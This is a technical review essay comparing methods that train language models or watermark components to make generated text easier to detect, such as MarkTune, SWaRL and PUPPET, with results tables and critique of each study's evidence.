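The detector comes from GaussMark, an earlier watermark that adds a little random noise, which serves as the secret key, to some of the model's weights. To test a text, the detector computes which direction to move those weights to make the text more probable under the base model, then measures how closely that direction lines up with the noise. For any text written without the key, the result follows a standard normal distribution over random choices of the key, so a threshold of 2.33 gives an FPR of 1%.

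GaussMark alone has an awkward trade-off, since more noise strengthens the signal and also damages the model. MarkTune starts with weak noise and then uses GRPO to reward text that scores well on the test. Zhao and colleagues tested 200-token outputs from Qwen3-4B-Base on 500 prompts per task:

| Method | News: TPR at 1% FPR | News: perplexity | ELI5: TPR at 1% FPR | ELI5: perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
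| No watermark | 1.0% | 4.92 | 1.0% | 2.67 |
| GaussMark | 78.8% | 5.16 | 73.4% | 2.83 |
| MarkTune | 96.4% | 5.04 | 94.2% | 2.78 |
| Green list, milder setting | 96.4% | 5.51 | 71.0% | 3.04 |
| SynthID | 98.6% | 5.05 | 94.6% | 2.76 |

The training raised detection by about 20 points and removed some of the damage done by GaussMark's heavier noise. The results were then roughly level with SynthID's. Results with Llama-2-7B were similar on news, but on ELI5 the higher TPR (93.0% against 62.2%) came with slightly higher perplexity (8.19 against 8.13).

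The pull towards human text seems to have been essential. When Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the standard KL penalty towards the base model, training no longer improved on GaussMark at the same quality, presumably because that penalty also penalises the watermark. The pull towards human text penalises only changes that make human text less probable. An idealised calculation shows that, near the best possible model, a small step in the right direction raises the watermark score in proportion to the step's size, while the loss on human text grows only with the square of that size.

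Good perplexity doesn't rule out worse performance on real tasks, so Zhao and colleagues also ran three benchmarks. None of the three weight-based watermarks they compared lowered accuracy much on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. On school mathematics and short programming tasks, MarkTune ranked first or second and reduced accuracy less than GaussMark did, especially on programming. GaussMark needs more noise for the same signal, which may be why it did worse there.

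### Two adapters and one score

*Can You Finetune Your Binoculars?* (Elhassan, Orvieto and colleagues, 2025) trained the two related models that the Binoculars detector compares. It did not use reinforcement learning. Both models are copies of Llama 3.1 8B with an adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay frozen. One copy, the performer, writes the text, and the other, the observer, helps to score it.

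The Binoculars score is a smooth function of both models' probabilities, so the program can adjust the adapters directly to widen the gap between human and generated text. (The "human" text in training comes from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that ChatGPT generated.) But the algorithm, as written, treats the generated text as fixed and changes how the two models score it. Unlike PPO, it has no step that makes high-scoring text more likely. The performer's writing changes only because it uses the same weights to score text and to generate it.

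Balancing the goals proved hard. The score is a ratio, which can grow without limit but can't fall much, so a plain weighted sum let the detection term run away. Training could also swing back and forth between watermarks that were too strong and too weak. Elhassan and colleagues therefore set a ceiling L₀ on the performer's loss on the training conversations, much like the quality floor in the last section, and tried two penalties for exceeding it:

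exponential: exp(L − L₀)

quadratic: max(L − L₀, 0)²

The quadratic penalty has no effect until the loss passes the ceiling. The exponential penalty pushes the loss down with nearly full strength even when the loss is below the ceiling, so in practice it acts like an ordinary task term. That may be why it was the more stable of the two.

Before training, the Binoculars score had an AUROC of 0.950. With the exponential penalty, it rose to 0.968 both when the weight λ was 0.01 and when it was 0.00001. If λ is the weight on detection, as it is in Elhassan and colleagues' original loss, cutting it to a thousandth made no difference, so the gain may well have come from ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. They also trained a version without a watermark, but they report only its task results, not its detectability.

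Larger weights made detection worse, with AUROC falling to 0.868 at λ = 0.1 and 0.832 at λ = 1. Elhassan and colleagues attribute this to excessive optimisation, but training may instead have pushed the score in the wrong direction. In the original Binoculars, a low score indicates machine-generated text. The constrained objective, as printed, raises the score of generated text and lowers that of human text, although an earlier passage describes the reverse. Since generated text starts with lower scores than human text, raising them would first bring the two groups closer together, and AUROC would drop before it recovered.

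The task results are surprisingly good. The watermarked model (λ = 0.01) scored 75.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 68.1% on MMLU, compared with 68.2% and 64.4% for the version trained without a watermark. It was slightly worse at predicting the last word of a passage, with a perplexity of 3.40 compared with 3.14. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that watermarking improves structured reasoning. I doubt it, because nothing in the objective relates to mathematics. The gain on GSM8K is too large to come from a lucky choice of questions, but it could come from a lucky training run, and they would need several runs of each version to rule that out. They didn't test resistance to paraphrasing, and they call the method a proof of concept.

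*OpenMarkX* (2025) also trains two networks together without a reward. A student language model learns alongside a small network of 1.16 million weights that decides which tokens carry the watermark, while a frozen teacher model serves as the reference. The evaluation includes running the detector on unmarked outputs from the same base model, a check that would have improved the studies above. With the threshold set for 1% false positives on human text, the detector flagged 1.28% of these outputs. A detector that had learned the base model's style would have flagged far more, so this one was recognising the watermark.

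### Training only the choice of favoured tokens

All these methods change the language model's weights, so any of them could damage its other abilities. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model frozen and trains only the component that picks the green tokens.

In their system a language model rewrites an existing text and adds a watermark as it goes. A small network, the mapping model, reads the original and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of being green. During training the program draws a green list from these probabilities, and the frozen model writes a paraphrase with a bonus for green tokens. To test a text, the mapping model reads it and computes new probabilities, and the detection score D is the average probability of the tokens in the text. (The printed formula averages logarithms,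 which would make every score negative. The description and the rest of the reward only make sense with plain probabilities.)

An and colleagues want the watermark to survive honest editing and to disappear after malicious editing. The worry is spoofing. Someone takes a harmless marked text, inserts hate speech, and shows that the provider's own detector attributes the result to the provider. So during training another model, Qwen3-14B, paraphrases each marked text, flips its sentiment, and helps to produce a version with hate speech inserted. The obvious reward is

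D(marked) + D(marked, paraphrased) − D(marked, sentiment flipped) − D(marked, hate speech inserted) − D(unmarked)

The last term causes trouble because it can push the score of unmarked text too low. If that score falls to 0.1, a spoofed text with a score of 0.3 still looks marked by comparison, and there is hardly any room to push its score lower. An and colleagues replace the last term with −|D(unmarked) − 0.5|, which keeps the score of unmarked text near the middle of the scale, so that marked text can move above 0.5 and spoofed text below it.

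They trained variants of the system with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on 200 news texts. The figures are AUROCs in percent, measured against unmarked text. Higher is better in the first two columns, and lower is better in the last two.

| Version | Marked | Paraphrased | Sentiment flipped | Hate speech inserted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reward, anchor at 0.5 | 97.3 | 95.1 | 31.8 | 1.3 |
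| No anchor | 98.5 | 99.0 | 52.0 | 15.9 |
| Anchor at 0.7 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 13.9 | 0.9 |
| No detection term | 94.7 | 97.1 | 31.2 | 0.3 |
| No paraphrase term | 90.6 | 77.1 | 27.9 | 10.7 |
| No spoofing terms | 97.0 | 96.8 | 45.6 | 2.6 |
| No gradient through the detector | 96.4 | 78.6 | 80.1 | 59.9 |

The anchor slightly reduces detection and considerably increases resistance to spoofing. An and colleagues say results are stable for anchors between 0.3 and 0.7. That is fair for three of the four columns, but an anchor of 0.7 beat their default on all four.

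The bottom row relates to the two effects described at the start of this section. The mapping model both chooses the green list and computes the score, so every change to it alters both the text and the detector. A standard reinforcement learning update accounts only for the effect on the text. When An and colleagues left out the effect on the detector, flipping the sentiment no longer removed the watermark (the AUROC was 80.1, compared with 31.8 when both effects were included). Xu and colleagues capture both effects by alternating between them, and a system that dropped either one would probably lose much of its signal.

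### A watermark that turned into a hate-speech detector

The reward above has a loophole. The mapping model can earn the hate-speech term without looking for a watermark, by recognising hate speech and giving every token in such a text a green probability near zero.

An and colleagues found that training exploits the loophole. They trained a version that anchored only the original unmarked texts. They then applied the same three edits to unmarked texts and measured whether the detector could tell the edited texts from the originals. Neither set was watermarked, so the AUROC should have been close to 0.5. Instead, it was near zero for hate speech and flipped sentiment and high for paraphrases, because the network had learned to recognise the edits. In use, the high score for paraphrases would be the most harmful, because a person's own text could look watermarked after someone reworded it.

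The remedy is to apply the edits to unmarked texts during training too, and to anchor each of those versions at 0.5. Any gain the network makes on marked text by reacting to hate speech itself is then cancelled by a loss on the unmarked text. This brought all three AUROCs closer to 0.5, but An and colleagues say only that the network became less accurate at recognising the edits, so the loophole is narrower but may still be open.

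The ablations hint at a leftover sensitivity to hate speech. With the spoofing terms removed from the reward, the AUROC for inserted hate speech was still only 2.6. Something other than the reward for removing the watermark must be pushing those scores down, and this sensitivity would explain it.

This also affects the main result. An and colleagues rank methods by an overall score that averages the two desirable AUROCs with 100 minus each of the two undesirable ones. Their method scored 89.8 on these news texts, compared with 75.2 for the system it started from and 43.5 for the ordinary green list. But an AUROC of 50 for spoofed text already protects the provider, because the detector then can't tell spoofed text from unmarked text. Lowering this AUROC from 50 to 1.3 adds about 12 points to the overall score but very little protection. The green list did better on plain detection, scoring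 100 against 97.3 for their method.

The reward doesn't include text quality, which An and colleagues list as a limitation because training could degrade the text without penalty. They instead tuned the competing methods to similar perplexity, but the perplexities weren't very similar. Their method's was 9.01 on news with Llama, against 8.27 for the green list, and 11.19 on long answers with Qwen2.5-7B, against 9.23.

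The learned watermark did better when GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, judged the text. On a scale from 1 to 3, GPT-4o rated text quality at 2.824 for the learned watermark and 2.830 for the green list, which is almost no difference. For how well the paraphrases kept the original meaning, the learned watermark scored 2.648, the highest of the six methods, and the green list scored 2.412. This is probably mostly because the language model is frozen. The mapping model decides which tokens get a bonus, but it can't change the size of the bonus or the language model itself, which limits how much it can harm the text. However, GPT-4o rated no paraphrases without a watermark, so these scores only compare watermarks with one another and don't show how much watermarking lowers quality.

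The mapping model must be trained again for each language model. Training takes 1,000 steps of about five minutes each on four Nvidia B200 processors, or roughly three and a half days, and most of that time is spent generating the edited texts.

### Code, where tests can supply the task score

Computer code leaves little room for a watermark in the choice of tokens, as experiments by Fernandez and colleagues showed. But it is well suited to training, because unit tests provide an easily computed task score that is hard to dispute.

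*Optimizing Token Choice for Code Watermarking* (2025) keeps the language model frozen, as An and colleagues do, and uses GRPO to train a small watermark model that steers the language model's choice of tokens. The design is meant to let a provider attach the trained watermark model to other language models without retraining it.

Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWaRL*, follow Xu and colleagues more closely and train the model and the detector together. The model is a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coder with an adapter, and the detector is CodeBERT, a small network for reading code. For each task the model writes up to four programs. Each program earns

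0.4 × (detector score) + 0.6 × (share of unit tests passed)

minus a KL penalty. At regular intervals the detector trains on the model's latest programs and on reference code from elsewhere.

These weights favour correctness, but a high detector score can still outweigh failed tests. A program that passes every test and has a detector score of 0 earns 0.6. One that passes half the tests and has a detector score of 0.9 earns 0.66, so GRPO would reinforce the broken program over the working one. Counting the detector score only for programs that pass every test, like the conditional reward in the last section, would prevent this.

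Javidnia and colleagues tested the result on two standard collections of short programming tasks. The table shows how often the first attempt worked and the AUROC of each watermark's detector.

| Method | HumanEval: working code | HumanEval: AUROC | MBPP: working code | MBPP: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No watermark | 55.2% | – | 52.5% | – |
| Green list (WLLM) | 30.8% | 0.771 | 25.5% | 0.890 |
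| SWEET | 42.0% | 0.798 | 35.5% | 0.898 |
| Sampling watermark (EXP-edit) | 55.0% | 0.486 | 52.1% | 0.598 |
| SWaRL | 58.2% | 0.725 | 53.4% | 0.908 |

The green list broke almost half of the working programs, and the sampling watermark left the code intact but was close to undetectable. SWaRL is the only method here that keeps code working and is somewhat detectable, but its detection is still weak. On HumanEval and the extended versions of both collections, its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.78, below that of both green-list methods. Javidnia and colleagues report no TPR at a low FPR, and with AUROCs in this range, that TPR could be very low.

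SWaRL's code also worked slightly more often than the unmarked model's, possibly because its reinforcement learning rewarded passing tests, while the unmarked model had only supervised training. A model trained on the test reward alone might have improved more, and the difference would show how much the watermark lowered the success rate, but Javidnia and colleagues didn't train one. The results also varied by benchmark. With ten attempts at each task, success on HumanEval rose from 69.3% to 78.6%, but on MBPP it fell from 72.0% to 71.0%.

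The detection result also lacks a control. The detector learned to recognise the unmarked model's programs before the reinforcement learning began, but Javidnia and colleagues don't report how well it did at that point. Xu and colleagues' comparable figure for Llama's news text was already 0.9963. Without SWaRL's starting figure, we can't tell how much of its 0.908 on MBPP comes from a learned watermark and how much from the ordinary style of a small Qwen model.

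## Can training make a model both easier to detect and better at its task?

Unlike SWaRL, PUPPET compares its jointly trained model with one trained on the detector score alone and another trained on the task score alone. This shows what each reward adds and what is lost by combining them. Saito and colleagues conclude that detectability and task performance can rise together. Their results support this for long answers and news summaries, but the evidence for essays is weaker, and their claim that PUPPET beats watermarks depends heavily on one surprising result.

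### The main experiment

Saito and colleagues trained separate copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer ELI5 questions, summarise groups of news articles from Multi-News, and write essays on IELTS topics. They trained each copy on 5,000 prompts and tested it on 200 others. The detector score came from OpenAI's 2019 detector. The task score was ROUGE-L for answers and summaries, and the GPT-OSS-20B judge's mark for essays. The two scores had equal weight (α = 0.5).

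The five watermarks ran on the untrained Llama-3 at a toolkit's default settings. Of these, Unigram uses one fixed green list for the whole text, and K-SemStamp steers whole sentences towards favoured regions of meaning.

| Method | Answers: ROUGE-L | Summaries: ROUGE-L | Essays: judge | Answers: AUROC | Summaries: AUROC | Essays: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 22.9 | 26.5 | 6.77 | 97.1 | 92.8 | 87.0 |
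| PUPPET | 25.8 | 28.0 | 7.19 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.3 |
| Green list (KGW) | 23.5 | 26.6 | 6.75 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| SynthID | 23.5 | 26.5 | 6.76 | 93.5 | 96.5 | 99.3 |
| Unigram | 23.2 | 26.7 | 6.73 | 93.1 | 94.5 | 98.8 |
| EXP-Gumbel | 22.6 | 26.5 | 4.81 | 98.7 | 94.4 | 98.2 |
| K-SemStamp | 22.6 | 25.5 | 6.73 | 96.2 | 96.7 | 96.5 |

PUPPET improved on the base model in every column, and all three gains in task score are statistically significant. It also learned quickly on ELI5, where AUROC reached 100.0 after 1,000 training prompts and both scores levelled off within about 2,000.

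The watermarks lowered task scores very little in this experiment. Only EXP-Gumbel on essays and K-SemStamp on summaries scored significantly below the unmarked model, and three of the five watermarks scored slightly above it on ELI5. PUPPET's lead of 2.3 ROUGE-L points over the green list on ELI5 therefore comes from task training, not from avoiding a loss caused by watermarking.

EXP-Gumbel's essay scores are also oddly similar across models. Its essays scored 4.81 with Llama-3 and between 4.86 and 4.98 with three sizes of Qwen3, although the models scored between 6.77 and 7.86 without a watermark. Since the watermark lowers such different models to nearly the same score, it probably makes the text repeat itself or breaks it in some other way.

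The other losses were small, but earlier benchmarks found large ones, possibly because many earlier evaluations left out the chat template, the set of markers that shows an assistant model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. Saito, Koike and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation in *機械文としての検出されやすさと文章の品質は両立する* (roughly, "Detectability as machine text and text quality are compatible"), a Japanese conference paper from two months before the main study. With a green-list watermark and no template, Qwen3-8B's essays scored 3.79 out of 5, compared with 4.36 for unwatermarked essays. With the template, the watermarked essays scored 4.37. But the unwatermarked model always had the template in this test, so the lower score may be due mostly to the missing template rather than the watermark. There is stronger evidence that default watermarks barely lower quality when the template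 is used, although SynthID still significantly lowered Llama-3's essay score, from 3.97 to 3.84.

### What each reward contributes

The trade-off is clearest in the essay task. The figures for the two single-reward versions come from the changes Saito and colleagues report relative to the base model.

| Reward used in training | AUROC | Judge's mark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 87.0 | 6.77 |
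| Detector only | 99.9 | about 6.5 |
| Detector and task | 99.3 | 7.19 |
| Task only | no reliable gain | about 7.6 |

The joint model beats its starting point on both measures, but its essays score about 0.4 below those of the task-only model. The second comparison matters more to a provider deciding whether to add a detector reward, because the provider could have trained the task-only model with the same prompts and judge. The joint model's essay scores improved about half as much as the task-only model's. The loss may be smaller in ROUGE-L, where task-only training gained up to 3.1 points and joint training gained 2.9 on answers and 1.5 on summaries.

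A rough calculation shows what sacrifice to expect. Suppose that the two normalised scores are roughly normally distributed with correlation ρ. When the program selects pairs by the equally weighted sum, the average gap in task score between the chosen and the rejected response is

√((1 + ρ) / 2)

times what it would be if the program selected by task score alone. For uncorrelated scores this is 71%. On essays the joint model kept 0.42 of a possible 0.8, or about 53%, which would correspond to a ρ of about −0.45. The gain from training need not be proportional to the gap within the pairs, so this is only a guide. Still, a moderate negative correlation would also explain why detector-only training lowered the essay mark.

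The joint model seems to have lost much less detectability, keeping 95% of the detector-only gain in AUROC. That figure understates the difference between the two models, because both are close to the maximum AUROC of 100. Saito and colleagues also trained essay models at seven values of α from 0 to 1. AUROC changed little once α reached 0.1. The share of essays caught at a low false positive rate depended more strongly on α, and a provider had to accept a lower mark from the judge to increase it.

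Results for Qwen3-8B were more mixed. On answers and summaries, joint training kept between 84% and 98% of the detector-only gain and between 89% and 131% of the task-only gain. A figure above 100% means that the joint model scored higher on the task than the task-only model. This could be due to chance, since Saito and colleagues report single training runs. On essays, joint training kept only 59% of the gain in AUROC, and the judge's score rose only from 7.63 to 7.65.

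The trade-off was already visible in the first version of the method. Saito, Koike and colleagues (2025), in *PUPPET*, used PPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to summarise BBC news. They built their own detector, which flagged about 5% of human summaries, and used BARTScore as the task reward. (BARTScore measures how probable a text-generating network called BART finds one text given another, and higher is better.)

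| Detector weight, task weight | Machine summaries caught | Median perplexity | BARTScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 80.0% | 26.4 | 0.650 |
| 1, 0 | 89.1% | 32.1 | 0.642 |
| 1, 0.5 | 87.8% | 32.7 | 0.642 |
| 1, 1 | 85.9% | 23.4 | 0.651 |
| 1, 2 | 85.2% | 23.1 | 0.654 |

With equal weights on detection and the task, the detector caught about six percentage points more of the summaries, and BARTScore did not change significantly. But every increase in the task weight reduced detection, and the detection and quality measures had correlations below −0.9. The 2025 model preserved summary quality, while the 2026 models improved it. The two studies used different algorithms, detectors, data and task rewards, so comparing them doesn't show which difference led to the improvement.

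### Would task training plus a watermark do better?

PUPPET's models had task training and the watermarked models had none, which makes the main comparison unfair. Saito and colleagues answer this by applying the green list to the task-only model. Detection rose to the usual level for a green list, with AUROCs of 99.6, 99.3 and 100.0, but the gains in task score disappeared:

| Model | Answers: ROUGE-L | Summaries: ROUGE-L | Essays: judge |
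| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 22.9 | 26.5 | 6.77 |
| Base model with green list | 23.5 | 26.6 | 6.75 |
| Task-only model with green list | 23.5 | 26.5 | 6.76 |
| PUPPET | 25.8 | 28.0 | 7.19 |

They conclude that watermarking largely cancels the benefit of task training. This would strongly support joint training, but the result is very hard to explain. The same watermark at the same strength lowered the base model's essay score by 0.02 and the task-only model's by about 0.8. Watermarking doesn't inherently make good essays worse, because Qwen3-14B's essays scored 7.86 without the green list and 7.88 with it.

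The way a green list works also suggests that it would only partly reduce the effect of task training. Suppose two words are equally likely at some position, and training has slightly raised the score of the better one. If both words are green or both are red, the watermark doesn't change this advantage. If they differ in colour, a bonus of δ = 2 gives the green word 88% of the probability, and the same small rise in score changes the probabilities only 42% as much as it would without the watermark. With lists of equal size, the colours match half the time, so about 70% of the training's effect should survive. Essays involve much more than choices between two words, so the actual share may differ.

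Evidence from safety training supports the same conclusion. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested whether watermarks disturb what models learned from training to be helpful, truthful and safe. They found that watermarks do, though the effects vary by model. Truthfulness fell in all four models of the main test. With a green list, Phi-3-Mini's refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 14.2 percentage points, while Qwen2-7B's fell by 7 points and its rate of unsafe answers rose by 1.2 points. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for harmless requests was stable. If a green list wiped out preference training, these models would have lost far more of their trained behaviour.

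One simple explanation is that the watermarking program loaded the base model without the trained adapter. The scores would then differ from those of the plain watermark only by sampling noise, and they do match to within 0.1 on all three tasks. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened, and a difference in sampling settings might also have contributed. The code is public, so another team could easily repeat the run. If 70% of the task-only gain survived watermarking in that run, the watermarked essays would score about 7.3 with an AUROC near 100, and task training followed by a green list would beat PUPPET on both measures.

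Selecting among several watermarked answers is another option that the experiment leaves out. Verma and colleagues sampled two to four watermarked answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. If the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the better of two answers scores on average

σ / √π ≈ 0.56σ

above a single answer, so two samples make up for any watermarking loss smaller than that. In the tests, two to four samples largely restored truthfulness and safety. Detection barely changed: for Llama-3.1-8B with a green list, the share of marked answers missed went from 6.5% to 6.4%, at an FPR of 5.9%.

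This comparison has the same weakness as PUPPET's because it sets the best of several marked answers against a single unmarked one. It does show that a provider can combine a watermark with optimisation for quality. But the provider must generate and score extra answers for every user, whereas PUPPET requires most of its extra computation during training.

### Stronger watermarks and false accusations

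At the default of δ = 2, the green list caught 75.8% of ELI5 answers and 83.5% of summaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Saito and colleagues also ran it at δ = 5 and δ = 10, which raised both figures to nearly 100%. On answers, ROUGE-L fell from 22.9 for the unmarked model to 22.3 at δ = 5 and 20.7 at δ = 10. On summaries, it fell from 26.5 to 25.3 and 22.1. So a green list can match PUPPET's detection on these tasks, but even δ = 5 reduces quality slightly.

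SynthID can be made easier to detect without significantly reducing task quality. By default, two candidate tokens compete in each match. In the March 2026 study, Saito and colleagues tried three, which raised Llama-3's average AUROC from 0.968 to 0.994. None of the three task scores fell significantly, and the essay mark rose slightly, from 3.84 to 3.89. Quality suffered only at five candidates. The main study tested SynthID only at two, so its results understate how detectable the watermark can be with almost no loss of quality.

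False accusations matter most for essays, because teachers may use the result against a student. Essays are also PUPPET's weakest task at a fixed false positive rate. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3's texts that each method detected.

| Method | Answers, 1% FPR | Summaries, 1% FPR | Essays, 1% FPR | Essays, 0.1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 82.5 | 58.5 | 10.5 | 5.0 |
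| PUPPET | 100.0 | 96.5 | 84.5 | 75.5 |
| Green list (KGW) | 89.8 | 95.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
| SynthID | 17.3 | 69.5 | 85.5 | 68.0 |

PUPPET and the green list had similar AUROCs on essays, 99.3 and 99.9. At an FPR of 1%, however, detection missed 31 of the 200 essays with PUPPET and two with the green list. Saito and colleagues attribute the gap to the very low starting point, since the detector caught only about a tenth of the base model's essays.

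For a provider concerned mainly with essays, the default green list is therefore the better detector, and it doesn't change the judge's score. PUPPET's score is 0.42 higher, but it misses more essays. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the doubtful run above, because adding a watermark to a task-trained model might both improve essay detection and raise the score.

### Larger models

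Larger Qwen3 models are harder to detect, but training with PUPPET made up for most of the difference. After training, the average AUROC was 97.1 for the 4-billion-parameter model, 94.1 for the 8-billion model and 97.4 for the 14-billion model.

ROUGE-L also rose significantly on answers and summaries at every model size. The largest gain was for the 14-billion-parameter model's summaries, from 24.0 to 28.3, while their AUROC rose from 76.4 to 99.1. These are the study's best results for joint training, because the base model was large and hard to detect.

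The essay results are much less favourable:

| Qwen3 model | Base: AUROC | Base: judge | PUPPET: AUROC | PUPPET: judge | Green list: AUROC | Green list: judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 79.9 | 7.50 | 96.0 | 7.53 | 99.5 | 7.57 |
| 8 billion | 66.6 | 7.63 | 85.6 | 7.65 | 99.9 | 7.78 |
| 14 billion | 65.1 | 7.86 | 93.6 | 7.81 | 99.8 | 7.88 |

PUPPET made the essays easier to detect without significantly changing their marks. But an untrained model watermarked with a default green list had a higher AUROC and a slightly higher mark at every model size. For the 4-billion and 14-billion parameter models, PUPPET surpassed watermarks on task performance for answers and summaries but not for essays, although Saito and colleagues write that it did so consistently.

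These models start almost a point above Llama-3, so their marks may have had little room to rise under this judge. The detector probably matters too. When Saito and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with MAGE, a newer detector, the essay mark rose significantly from 7.63 to 7.85 and MAGE's AUROC rose from 91.3 to 95.3.

### A detector from 2019

The target detector is old for this field. According to the model card for the smaller version of OpenAI's detector, its developers trained it to tell the output of GPT-2, a 2019 model, from ordinary web text. It recognised about 95% of GPT-2's output, which they considered too low to rely on the detector alone. They also found text from larger models harder to classify. The card strongly advises against using the detector on suspected ChatGPT text to justify accusing students.

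A provider can train with an old detector if it will use the same one after release, because training teaches the model to write text that the detector recognises. But an old detector leaves more room for improvement than a newer one would. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT already detect Llama-3's text almost perfectly before training. So does FakeSpotAI, another classifier built on RoBERTa, with AUROCs of at least 99.7 on the three tasks.

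A provider that only needs to distinguish its model's text from human writing could therefore run Binoculars and use all of the training to improve quality. Saito and colleagues don't report whether the task-only model stays this easy to detect. If it does, the detector reward adds little for this purpose. The reward could still help the provider tell its own model's text from another model's, which is harder and is the subject of later tests.

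Saito and colleagues trained Llama-3 with five newer detectors in place of OpenAI's. The AUROC was 100.0 in 10 of the 15 combinations of detector and task, compared with 7 before training. Task scores mostly rose too, but for summaries, training with two of the detectors made one measure worse. With FakeSpotAI, which already detected every summary, ROUGE-L fell from 26.5 to 26.1. The normalisation may have magnified meaningless differences between the detector's scores. With MAGE, ROUGE-L rose to 29.2 but AUROC fell from 97.2 to 95.4.

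Detectability and essay quality conflicted less with MAGE than with OpenAI's detector. The joint model's essay mark reached 7.31, compared with 7.19 in the main experiment, though AUROC rose only to 94.2. A provider that can choose its detector might look for one that detects model text more easily when it is well written.

### What the higher task scores mean

A gain of 2.9 ROUGE-L points on ELI5 may not mean that the answers are better. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) reports that, on the same collection of questions, copying the question five times scored 20.0, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers. A language model scored 24.4, yet people preferred the human answer in 68% of comparisons and the model's in only 14%. These scores aren't directly comparable with PUPPET's 25.8, because the human reference answers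 differ, but they show that nonsense and a good human answer can score within a few points of each other.

Copying the question works partly because longer text tends to score higher on ROUGE-L. Longer text could also be easier to detect, as Xu and Zubiaga found with other detectors, so a model might improve on both of PUPPET's measures just by writing longer answers. In the 2025 experiment, adding BARTScore to the reward made the summaries longer. Saito and colleagues argued that this hadn't helped their detector, because the longer summaries were harder to detect than those from detector-only training. The 2026 study doesn't report answer lengths, so it's unclear whether length had this effect on ELI5.

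Readers may even prefer summaries with a lower ROUGE-L. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) notes that people substantially preferred summaries from prompted models such as GPT-3, although these scored significantly lower on ROUGE than summaries from older models trained for the task. Training Llama-3 to write more like the reference summaries could therefore make its summaries less appealing to readers.

Saito and colleagues checked the ROUGE-L results with BARTScore, which training had not used as a reward. BARTScore rose from −3.72 to −3.54 on answers and from −2.98 to −2.86 on summaries. The gain on answers corresponds to about a 20% higher average probability per token. This is evidence that PUPPET did more than exploit word matching. But BARTScore also measures similarity to a reference, and the researchers did not ask people which answers they preferred.

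GPT-OSS-20B both provided the reward in training and graded the test essays, so the essay gain has no independent check. The test essays were on new topics, which rules out memorised answers, but the trained model may still have learned to favour whatever GPT-OSS-20B scores highly.

Model judges have biases that could affect these marks. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), which collected more than 94,000 judgments comparing human and machine summaries, found that model judges preferred machine summaries more strongly when these shared fewer word sequences with the human ones. Because of such a bias, rewarding a model for sounding like a machine could raise its marks. That can't be the main cause of PUPPET's gain, though, because detector-only training lowered the essay mark by 0.3. The greater risk is that the task reward trained the model to suit one judge's preferences. A second judge from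 another company, or a few hundred human marks, would test this at modest cost.

### Training on one task, writing on another

A released model has to handle many tasks besides the one it was trained on. In the main study, improvements in both detection and ROUGE-L carried over to other tasks. A Llama-3 model trained only on ELI5 had an AUROC of 97.3 on summaries and 94.9 on essays, up from 92.8 and 87.0 before training. Training on essays, which didn't use ROUGE-L, still raised the ROUGE-L score on answers from 22.9 to 24.2.

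Essay quality did not carry over. The table shows the judge's mark for each model after training on each task.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on answers | Trained on summaries | Trained on essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.77 | 6.64 | 6.44 | 7.19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.50 | 7.39 | 7.45 | 7.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.63 | 7.65 | 7.52 | 7.65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.86 | 7.73 | 7.44 | 7.81 |

The score fell in seven of the eight cases where training used a different task. Saito and colleagues say that training on other tasks didn't degrade Llama-3's performance, and neither of its two drops is statistically significant. But Qwen3-14B's drop from 7.86 to 7.44 is significant. That model had trained on summaries, the task where it made its largest gains. Rewarding overlap with news summaries may well teach habits that make essays worse.

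In their March 2026 study, Saito and colleagues found a different pattern with OUTFOX, another set of essays. The same judge model marked these essays up to 5 in half-point steps. Llama-3's mark rose from 3.97 to 4.33 after training on answers and to 4.25 after training on summaries, but only to 4.03 after training on the essays themselves. Training on answers also made the essays harder to detect, with AUROC falling from 0.947 to 0.897. When Qwen3-8B trained on these essays, its mark fell significantly, from 4.36 to 4.27.

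Direct essay training may have worked better later because the scoring changed. Half-point marks often tie, and the detector's score then decides which essay in the pair wins, whereas the main study used a continuous mark. The essay set also changed, so the cause is uncertain. Either way, the gain from 6.77 to 7.19 seems to depend on details of the set-up.

One remedy is to train on all the tasks together. Saito and colleagues combined the three sets of prompts and trained one Llama-3 model for two passes over the 15,000 examples. Detection matched that of the separately trained models after 5,000 examples, presumably because all three tasks used the same detector. Quality took longer because the tasks rewarded different things. Summaries and essays were as good as those from the separate models after about 20,000 examples, but ELI5 answers were still about one ROUGE-L point worse after 30,000.

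## Does the trained signal hold up after release?

When a provider publishes a model's weights, users run the model on their own machines and decide how to sample from it. A green-list or SynthID watermark is code that runs in the sampling step, outside the weights. Elhassan and colleagues point out that users can choose not to run this code, even if the provider supplies it with the model. Xu and colleagues add that a provider can't publish a model watermarked this way without also publishing the unwatermarked version. If training has put the signal into the weights, the model produces it without special code or extra computation per token.

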